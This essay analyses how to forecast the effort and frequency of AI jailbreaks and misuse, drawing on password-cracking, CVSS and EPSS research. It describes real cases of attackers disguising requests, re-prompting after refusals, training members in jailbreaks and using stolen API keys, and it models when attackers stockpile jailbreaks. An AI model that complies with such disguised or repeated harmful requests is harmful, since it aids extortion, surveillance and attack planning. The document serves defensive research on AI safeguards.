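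The best automated measure uses each password's lowest guess number across the four tuned tools. Up to about 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, the professionals never did much better than this measure and often did worse, so it erred slightly on the side of overestimating their success. Combining tools helps because some guess passwords that others miss. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try, but a tool that splits passwords into runs of letters, digits and symbols never guessed it. Ur and colleagues found that these two tools' guess numbers differed more than tenfold for 51% of the passwords that at least one of the two tools guessed.

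A single well-tuned tool was still good enough to rank password policies, because its errors on individual passwords largely averaged out, but it was a poor way to judge any one password. A single jailbreak method may likewise give a decent average over many harmful requests but a bad estimate for the one that matters most.

The automated measure became less reliable when the professionals adapted. After 10<sup>13</sup> guesses, a KoreLogic analyst studied the passwords guessed so far and wrote new rules. In a set of longer passwords (at least 12 characters of three or more kinds), the professionals had guessed very few by that point, but about a third by 10<sup>14</sup> guesses. Extending their earlier curve by a factor of ten, as Feng and colleagues did for jailbreaks, would have missed nearly all of this increase.

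KoreLogic's analysts were professionals, not criminals, and paid volunteers made up the passwords for research. But Ur and colleagues repeated the automated tests on simpler passwords from real leaks and got about the same results. The guess number also doesn't reflect the time and hardware each guess takes. In three days, Hashcat made 10<sup>15</sup> guesses on a $500 graphics chip, while the slowest tool made 10<sup>10</sup> on a $10,000 server.

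### The gap between online and offline guessing

A guess number is useful only if the defender knows how many guesses an attacker can make. An online attacker submits guesses through a site's login page, and the site can slow them down or lock them out after too many failures. An offline attacker has stolen the site's password file, which normally stores each password in scrambled form (a hash), and can test guesses against it on their own computers without anyone noticing.

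Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimated that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it survives a million guesses, and from offline guessing if it survives 10<sup>14</sup>. At 100 guesses a day, an online attacker would need 27 years to make a million guesses. Ur and colleagues' machine made about 10 billion guesses a second against a fast type of hash, so it could reach 10<sup>14</sup> in under three hours.

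Suppose a user replaces a password that takes 10<sup>7</sup> guesses with one that takes 10<sup>13</sup>. The new password is a million times stronger, but an online attacker would have failed against the old one too. An offline attacker still guesses the new one, in 17 minutes instead of a thousandth of a second. Florêncio and colleagues later called this range a "don't care" region. KoreLogic's results suggest that many passwords fall into it. The automated tools guessed very few of the 3,000 mixed-character passwords within ten million guesses, but the professionals guessed 44% within 10<sup>14</sup>, so perhaps 40% were stronger than they needed to be against online attacks and too weak against offline ones.

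Extra strength inside the gap can still help. If a site used a deliberately slow hash that made each guess take 10,000 times as much work, the 17 minutes would become almost four months, and an attacker might give up. But if the site stores passwords as plain text, no password is strong enough once someone steals the file. Florêncio and colleagues also found that offline attacks were possible in only a minority of the breaches reported around that time, which weakens the case for asking every user to prepare for one.

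### Severity scores and exploitation

Companies that run a lot of software can't fix every flaw at once, so many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide what to fix first. CVSS rates each published flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how much damage an attack could do and how technically difficult it is, so it partly measures attacker effort. It doesn't measure whether attackers are interested in the flaw.

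Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested the scores with the method that had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Just as doctors had compared the past smoking of cancer patients with that of similar people without cancer, they compared flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than picking flaws at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a significantly better warning sign, and the appearance of an exploit (a working attack on a flaw) on the black market was the best.

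More recent figures are more favorable to CVSS. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, about half of all flaws (50.7%) score 7 or higher, and these include 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following 30 days. High-scoring flaws were therefore nearly three times as likely to be exploited as the rest. The two results may differ because Allodi and Massacci compared flaws with similar characteristics, while these figures cover all scored flaws. Still, attackers exploited only about 6% of the high-scoring flaws that month, so a company that fixed them all would spend most of its effort on flaws nobody was attacking.

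### Why attackers reuse exploits

Black-market exploits make sense as a warning sign if attackers avoid unnecessary work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2017) developed this idea in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, using two million attack signatures, which are records from security software that recognises particular exploits. Developing an exploit takes a lot of work, but reusing it takes very little. They predicted that attackers who target large numbers of computers would mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. The data supported all three predictions.

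For example, suppose a criminal can earn $1 from each of a million computers. An old exploit still works on 60% of them, and a new one would work on those and another 20%. The new exploit alone would bring in $800,000, but it adds only $200,000 to what the criminal can already earn. If it costs $300,000 to develop, the criminal will keep using the old one until more people have installed the fix for it.

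The effort needed to exploit a new flaw therefore says little about the next attack while an old exploit still pays. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018), which cites this work, uses a flaw's impact and the complexity of attacking it together to estimate how many attacks it will attract. (Its "attack potential" is unrelated to the Common Criteria rating of the same name.)

Attackers probably reuse jailbreaks too, since someone with a working universal jailbreak has little reason to look for another. But a company that hosts a model can block a known jailbreak for all its users at once, whereas a software fix helps only the people who install it. Jailbreaks on hosted models should therefore stop being reused sooner than software exploits. On models that people have downloaded, an old jailbreak can work indefinitely.

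### Predicting exploitation from observed attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. EPSS uses a machine-learning model to find which flaws attackers have tended to exploit in the past, and doesn't calculate how much effort an attack would take. The inputs include the flaw's age, the software's maker, the CVSS details, online discussion and any public exploit code. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the third version was trained on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts and performed 82% better than its predecessors.

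With the fourth version, released in 2025, a company could fix 6% of all flaws instead of 50.7% and still cover about as many exploited ones as under the CVSS rule. About 47% of the flaws it fixed would be exploited within 30 days, compared with 6% under the CVSS rule. By Empirical Security's figures, raising the CVSS cutoff to 9.8 would also reduce the share of flaws to fix, to 10%, but would cover only 30% of the exploited ones.

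Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the current version of EPSS, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on data from May 2026. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. That model was more than a year old, and attackers had gained much better AI tools since its release, but its score was still about 20 times that of random guessing.

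The company that helps build EPSS produced these figures, and outsiders can't fully check them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of scoring systems, points out that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, model or code. EPSS can learn only from attacks that someone detects, so a careful spy who uses a flaw against a few targets may never appear in the data. The forecasts also go out of date, and the third version became slightly less accurate over two years.

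### Exploitation rates in 2026

Attackers exploited more flaws in the first half of 2026, but more flaws were also published, so it isn't clear that any given flaw has become more likely to be exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in that period. This was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

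The ratio may still rise, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, similar to the number in each of the two previous years, and the delay affects this count less.

Google's figures show much faster growth. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the monthly number of published flaws also doubled in 2026. If both figures cover the same period, the share of flaws that attackers exploit hardly changed. Google and VulnCheck would then disagree about how fast exploitation is growing, but neither would show that it is growing faster than publication. Defenders would still face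 twice as many attacks because the number of flaws doubled.

The evidence on speed is harder to reconcile:

| Source | Time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| CrowdSec, late 2024 to mid-2026 | within a day for 36% of 332 flaws, and within a week for 63% |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | within a week for 71% |

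The CrowdSec row comes from CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), and the Rapid7 row comes from Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The companies' figures probably differ so much because they track different flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only just started using, which lengthens its median, while CrowdSec sends out detection rules for new flaws and watches for the first attempts. The fall from 120 to 80 days in VulnCheck's data is therefore better evidence of a speed-up than any comparison between companies.

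How much AI contributed to the change is uncertain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In May, Google reported the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that has no fix yet) that it believed AI had helped develop. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). These totals vary enough that a handful of AI-made exploits would be hard to notice. AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), but investigators can easily miss an attacker's use of AI.

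Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. He concludes that the AI threat has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. That seems reasonable for flaws like these, which people reported so that developers could fix them. But the 1.3% rate is weak evidence about what happens when an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and keeps it secret, or uses AI to write an exploit for a public flaw.

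Any base rate also depends on who collects the data. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy servers, but the US government's list of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61. Garrity links much of the increase since 2024 to companies that began cataloguing WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale.

### Which conditions AI safeguard tests meet

Guess numbers predicted the professionals' success because Ur and colleagues combined several tuned attacks. AI evaluators could do the same by recording, for each harmful request, the smallest budget at which any attack in a varied set succeeds. Most of the data would come from the test by He and colleagues, which gave 11 attacks the same number of calls each.

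The result might not be as cautious as it was for passwords. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the automated search did nearly as well as the best participant who tried every scenario, but much worse than the participants as a group. Using a set of different attacks might close some of that gap.

The password measure also counts only the guesses made by whichever tool succeeds first. An attacker who doesn't know which tool that will be might need four times as many guesses to run all four. That difference is small on a scale that runs to 10<sup>13</sup>, but large for a jailbreaker who will lose an account after 50 suspicious queries.

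Ur and colleagues had two other advantages. A password guess is either right or wrong, so they didn't need a judge that might mistake a useless answer for a harmful one. Their targets also stayed the same throughout the test, as a stolen password file does, whereas companies change the safeguards on hosted models, sometimes in response to the attacks.

AI developers set the rate limits and bans, but their equivalent of the million-guess threshold is uncertain because it also depends on how many accounts one person can open. The comparison with passwords does not hold for offline attacks, because a strong enough password can survive the theft of the password file, while refusal training offers little protection once someone has the model's weights.

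AI safeguards may still have a "don't care" region. Suppose bans limit an attacker to 1,000 attempts. Raising the number needed for a jailbreak from 10,000 to ten million would then stop no additional attackers on the company's service, and it wouldn't stop a thief who has the weights. It could still help against people who open many accounts or practise on a similar open model, so a company would need to know how common such attackers are before deciding the improvement was wasted.

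The biggest difference between EPSS and tests of AI safeguards is the data available on real attacks. EPSS is trained on millions of observed attacks, and its forecasts can be checked against new results every month. Outside researchers who study AI safeguards have occasional misuse reports, which describe selected cases and rarely give the number of failed attempts. Developers can see far more in their own logs, but they miss attacks they don't recognise and everything that happens on downloaded models.

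A company could use those logs to build a modest version of EPSS. The company would list known jailbreaks, record testers' estimates of the effort needed to find and use each one, and check which ones appeared in real traffic over the next 30 days. The first version of EPSS had 16 variables and ran in a spreadsheet. FIRST publishes its scores without releasing the attack data behind them, so AI companies could probably share forecasts without publishing the jailbreaks.

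## Observed misuse of deployed AI systems

Researchers and companies have described enough cases of AI misuse to show what attackers spend their effort on. In most recent cases, attackers seem to have spent little of that effort on defeating a model's refusals, which is what robustness tests usually measure.

### Research attacks and real attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) described a similar mismatch in older machine-learning systems. It argued that real attackers use simple tactics, so companies saw little reason to defend against the elaborate attacks in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

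They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. A very good gradient attack would not appear among these pages, because it would have made the detector confident that the page was safe. The researchers say they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder had done so.

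Query counts can also misrepresent the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so ranking by speed might have reversed their order. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human work.

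Real systems also give attackers less information. Facebook's spam detection has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and the system doesn't return its verdict immediately. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that all six of the most studied attacks could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available.

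### Two million conversations

Attackers can practise on chatbots more easily than on spam filters, because anyone can send a query and read the reply at once. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) investigated whether users take advantage of this by writing sophisticated jailbreaks. They collected 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including two from red-teaming events at a hacker conference, and used software to score how toxic each side of a conversation was. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a success if the model's side did too. By this measure, there were about 110,000 attempts, of which a third succeeded.

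They then compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on 12 measures, using a sample of about 104,000 conversations. The measures included the length of the user's messages, the variety of their vocabulary, their reading difficulty, how well they compress, and how easily a language model can predict them. For each measure, the researchers calculated

$$\delta = P(X>Y)-P(X<Y),$$

where $X$ is the value for a random message from one group and $Y$ the value for a random message from the other. A $\delta$ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap at all.

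Of the 36 comparisons, 33 gave a $\delta$ between −0.15 and 0.15, which the researchers consider negligible. The largest difference was in length, with a $\delta$ of 0.20, so a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary one about 60% of the time. Messages from successful jailbreaks averaged 86 words, and ordinary messages averaged 46. In the one dataset that covered a long period, the complexity of users' messages barely changed between April 2023 and May 2024, while the models' replies became less toxic. Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreakers have reached a ceiling and that there is no endless arms race.

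The similarity in wording seems real, but it is weak evidence about effort. Someone can paste a long jailbreak from a forum in seconds, while a short prompt may be the attacker's 300th attempt. The study didn't measure how many attempts attackers made before succeeding or how long they worked.

Toxicity is also a poor way to find serious misuse. A toxicity measure would probably treat a polite request to debug password-stealing software as an ordinary conversation, but would count an exchange of insults as a successful jailbreak. People planning crimes also have good reason to avoid services that publish users' conversations.

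The argument for a ceiling is even weaker. It relies on the finding that none of the measures followed a power law, but some of them, such as the share of distinct words in a message, can't exceed 1 by definition. The exponential and lognormal distributions that the researchers tested as alternatives also have no upper limit, so ruling out a power law doesn't establish a ceiling. The study is decent evidence that people who casually provoke a chatbot write simple prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about criminals and spies.

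### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate nearly every stage of an extortion campaign, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). The criminal also used the model to help decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. That November, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that ran largely autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same way of working in every class of cyberattacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

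The evidence about Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and both of its factions set up AI units. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes training sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign operatives taught commanders to write prompts and jailbreaks. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The Islamic State also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, ASIS International reports. Members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, according to Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*.

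The table compares this case with six from Anthropic's 2026 report. An API key is a code that lets a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense.

| Attacker | Access | Skill | Persistence | How they avoided safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Claude Code with custom workflows | Professional | Over 20 organisations targeted; agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | No jailbreak described | Stole email from at least eight organisations |
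| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Included stolen API keys, one used for about three weeks | Mixed; often didn't understand the systems they entered | Repeated break-ins, some taking only hours | No jailbreak described; the keys pointed to their owners | Stole data on about 200 organisations through one supplier |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Claude, with many agents working in parallel | Trained in computing; one had interned at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted; research continued while the operators were away | No jailbreak described | Found unknown flaws in a security product; stole students' data |
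| French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen API keys, for a month | One person who built specialised tools with AI | 42 targets | Mixed traffic with that of the keys' owners | Got inside at least 14 targets |
| Russian-speaking criminals | API keys stolen from an AI vendor | Experienced in attacking hotel and finance platforms | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Attacked the companies' systems to get keys | Stole keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
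| Police academy student in China | Claude | No hacking needed | Tried again after a refusal | Re-prompted the model | Got guidance on suppressing dissent that named ten private citizens |
| Boko Haram | Six chatbots, with some paid subscriptions | Commanders trained by foreign operatives | Training over about two years; dedicated units | Disguised requests; learned jailbreaks | Got help with planning attacks and designing explosives, by former members' accounts |

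Attackers may have used a jailbreak even in cases where Anthropic doesn't describe one. But Anthropic describes refusals in its surveillance and propaganda cases and none in its main cyber cases, which suggests that refusals weren't a large obstacle in the cyber cases.

### What robustness curves would have predicted

A test that allowed several attempts could have predicted the student's success, because Claude refused at first and then complied after further prompting. ASR@N measures this kind of success when the attempts are turns in a conversation. However, the test would have needed to include requests about political surveillance, and it would not have covered a linked case in which the model complied over many sessions without any intervention.

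A curve would also have predicted that Boko Haram could get past some safeguards. The methods that the former members described mostly date from 2024 or earlier, when an expert could still break some models in minutes. The group's trainers supplied known techniques, so the right curve would have been one for beginners with ready-made jailbreaks. The training also let many people use those techniques without each having to find them. DW describes a cheaper arrangement, in which extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

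Newer models have stronger safeguards, but this kind of misuse is still possible. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in which US government investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The cyber cases are much harder to predict from a curve. Scanning a network, reading unfamiliar code and fixing a broken program are ordinary tasks for a security engineer, so a model that helps with them has not necessarily failed a robustness test. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from units linked to Iran's security agencies, but helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. A test that used only the explicit requests would have greatly overstated how well the safeguards worked.

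These attackers put much of their effort into getting access. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. When an attacker uses a stolen AI key, the key's owner is billed for the queries and receives any ban. The price of queries and accounts then matters much less to the attacker than the cost of finding another key. If a $500 search finds 50 working keys, each key costs the attacker $10.

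The other large investment was in software that let many AI agents work together for long periods. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out more for this orchestration than for technical skill. Scales that award points for expertise would not capture this difference, nor would a curve plotted against the number of attempts at a single request.

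### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak can also have large consequences without a confirmed attack. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and gave selected security organisations Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials.

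On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

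The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon found that Fable had identified several flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

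### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about what should count as a serious failure. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more severe and unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is more severe still. The company considers every jailbreak of Fable reported by then to be minor. In its June statement, it had said that testers had not found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of red-teaming.

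Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not trigger a recall. Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks, so Anthropic believed the same rule would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, supported the company. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that the capabilities Amazon described were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

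The government was more concerned about the model behind the safeguard. An official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear.

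Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave nobody a new capability, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Less capable models could find the flaws in Amazon's examples, but an attacker would want to use Fable on code with flaws that those models miss. The more important question is whether the same request would have got past the filters on that code and produced something useful. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its published comparison doesn't settle that question.

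More generally, narrow jailbreaks deserve to be taken seriously because they may save time for an attacker with few blocked requests. An evasion cost curve shows how much time an attacker must spend defeating safeguards to get a given number of harmful requests answered. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and no additional time to reuse, while a narrow one takes half an hour for each blocked request. The universal jailbreak saves time only if the attacker has more than 80 blocked requests. An attacker with 20 would spend ten hours on narrow jailbreaks instead of 40 on a universal one.

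Monitoring gives attackers with long projects a reason to look for a universal jailbreak, because finding many narrow ones involves more failed attempts that could get the account banned. But in the observed cases, the student had to overcome only one refusal, and several attackers apparently needed even less. A test that reports only universal jailbreaks would have missed these cases.

After the episode, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies began drafting a shared severity scale. The current proposal scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily someone can obtain it and turn it into an attack. Amazon's technique would presumably score high on ease, since it amounted to a simple request, and low on added capability. A robustness curve mostly measures ease, so on its own it would make this jailbreak look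 very serious.

### Misuse that nobody detects

Undetected misuse can badly distort estimates of who is attacking. Suppose 10,000 novices and 100 experts misuse a model. If the company detects half of the novices and 5% of the experts, it will see 5,000 novices and five experts. A forecaster who relied on the detected cases would conclude that experts make up about 0.1% of attackers, when the true share is about 1%.

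Published case studies are biased in the other direction. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The two biases don't cancel out, because the company can choose only among attackers it has already found. It identified at least one operation, a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group.

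Juelich's interviews do not depend on company logs, but they have their own selection problem. All 27 interviewees had survived, left the group and agreed to talk. Some may have exaggerated how much AI helped them, and none could describe what current members do.

Checking a robustness curve requires a count of failed attackers as well as successful ones. Fifty successes would be a 50% success rate among 100 attackers, but only 0.5% among 10,000. Threat reports rarely count the failures. Anthropic does report one clear failure, in which criminals tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and none worked. This is useful evidence about the company's access safeguards, but the criminals never got far enough to test the model's refusals.

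### Attackers who switch models

For an attacker who can switch models, the effort needed is

$$C=\min_{i:\,q_i\ge q^*} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the effort needed to break model $i$, $q_i$ is how capable that model is, and $q^*$ is the capability the job requires. Suppose breaking one model takes $100 and breaking another takes $10,000. If both are good enough, making the second a hundred times harder to break doesn't affect the attacker at all. If only the second is good enough, the attacker has to pay the full increase.

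The large difference in cost between Grok and Fable in FAR.AI's tests gives attackers a reason to switch models, and Boko Haram's use of six chatbots suggests that real groups do use several. Attackers can also move to models that no company can monitor. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished platform used a model running on its owners' computers. The platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

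A fall in misuse on one service is hard to interpret because attackers can switch to another. Anthropic's 2026 report includes only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Attackers may have preferred models that were easier to misuse, Fable's safeguards may have stopped them, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Fable was also available for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers.

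Some attackers will not accept a weaker model, as shown by the attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model. Against these attackers, the robustness of the most capable model matters a great deal. Forecasters need to know which tasks require that model, and the set of tasks changes whenever a competitor's model or an open model catches up.

### Attackers who wait

Today's attacks may also be milder than those to come because some attackers are saving their best jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of this decision. An attacker who waits could lose the jailbreak, because the developer may fix the weakness or someone else may report it. But if the jailbreak still works later, the attacker can use it on a more capable model.

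Let $\Delta$ be the delay in months. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every $h$ months, and its value grows by one unit every $\tau$ months, the time in which models' capabilities double. If using it now is worth one unit, the expected value of waiting is

$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

$$\Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right).$$

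The essay sets $\tau$ at 4.3 months, based on METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever the jailbreak's half-life exceeds about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
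| 60 months | 82 months | 7.8 times |

The last row uses roughly the median survival time of secret software flaws, which the essay gives as about five years. Jailbreaks on hosted models probably don't last nearly that long. Anthropic had a filter against Amazon's technique within three weeks, but Amazon had reported the technique. The model's conclusion depends heavily on the half-life of jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, which nobody has published.

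The model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. Suppose instead that the attacker keeps using it until it stops working, and that use shortens its half-life from $h$ to $h_u$. The best delay becomes

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h-h_u}{\ln 2}-\tau\right).$$

Waiting is now worthwhile only if secrecy adds more than about three months to the jailbreak's half-life. If use cuts the half-life from 12 months to one, the attacker should still wait nearly a year, but if use cuts it only to ten months, the attacker should start immediately and continue as models improve. An attacker who rarely triggers the filters therefore has less reason to wait than one whose jailbreak would attract attention at once.

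Impatience has a similar effect. A criminal may need money soon, or may expect the police to catch up. If there is a 50% chance every six months that the criminal will no longer be able to profit, a 12-month half-life effectively shrinks to four months. The best delay in the original model then falls from 13 months to about six weeks. Intelligence agencies can wait longer, so the argument applies better to them than to groups like ShinyHunters.

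The assumption about value matters just as much. The essay assumes that value grows by a fixed amount with each doubling of capability, but acknowledges that it might level off or grow faster. If value doubled each time, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would do best to wait forever. An attacker would have no reason to wait if weaker models were already good enough for the job.

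There is little direct evidence on whether attackers save jailbreaks for more capable models. If many had been saving them for a model as capable as Fable, one might expect a burst of strong attacks after its release. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, and it reported no cyber misuse of the model through August. This is mild evidence against a large stockpile of jailbreaks that work on Fable, although the attackers could have gone undetected or still be waiting.

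Red teams could measure the half-life themselves. They already have unpublished jailbreaks, and could try the ones they haven't reported to the developer on every new model for a year or two. The share that still worked after each release would give an estimate of $h$, at least for jailbreaks like theirs.

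## Uplift studies and the step from effort to harm

Someone with a working jailbreak still has to use the model's answers to cause harm, and might have been able to do so without them. Researchers use human uplift trials to measure how much a model helps. They give everyone the same task and randomly assign people to groups. One group can use the AI system and ordinary tools such as the internet, while a control group has only the ordinary tools. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from people who don't.

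Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference. If 10% of people succeed with AI and 5% succeed without it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 5 percentage points. If 0.2% succeed with it and 0.1% without, the ratio is still 2, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points. To forecast harm, researchers need to multiply the difference by the number of people who try.

Uplift trials usually remove the model's safeguards or use harmless tasks. They therefore study the stage after the one a robustness test covers, when the attacker has already got the model to cooperate.

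### Written plans

In 2025 Anthropic ran several trials in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. It wanted to compare its models with the internet, the most accessible alternative. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Some groups could use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

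The control group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, according to *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model. The ratio was 2.53, a little below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. The groups were small, so the ratio is very uncertain. Within those margins, it could be anywhere from 1.3 (50% against 38%) to 6.3 (76% against 12%), so the trial couldn't establish whether Opus 4 was over the limit.

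The ratio also has a maximum, because scores can't exceed 100%. *Claude 4 you safety and alignment*, an essay on the release, points out that a fivefold uplift on 25% would be 125%. If the control group scores 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, even with a perfect model.

A plan can earn most of the points on a rubric and still contain a mistake that would ruin it, so its score doesn't measure its chance of success. For this reason, Anthropic also counts critical failures. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying that the Claude 4 groups made "substantially fewer" of them than the control group.

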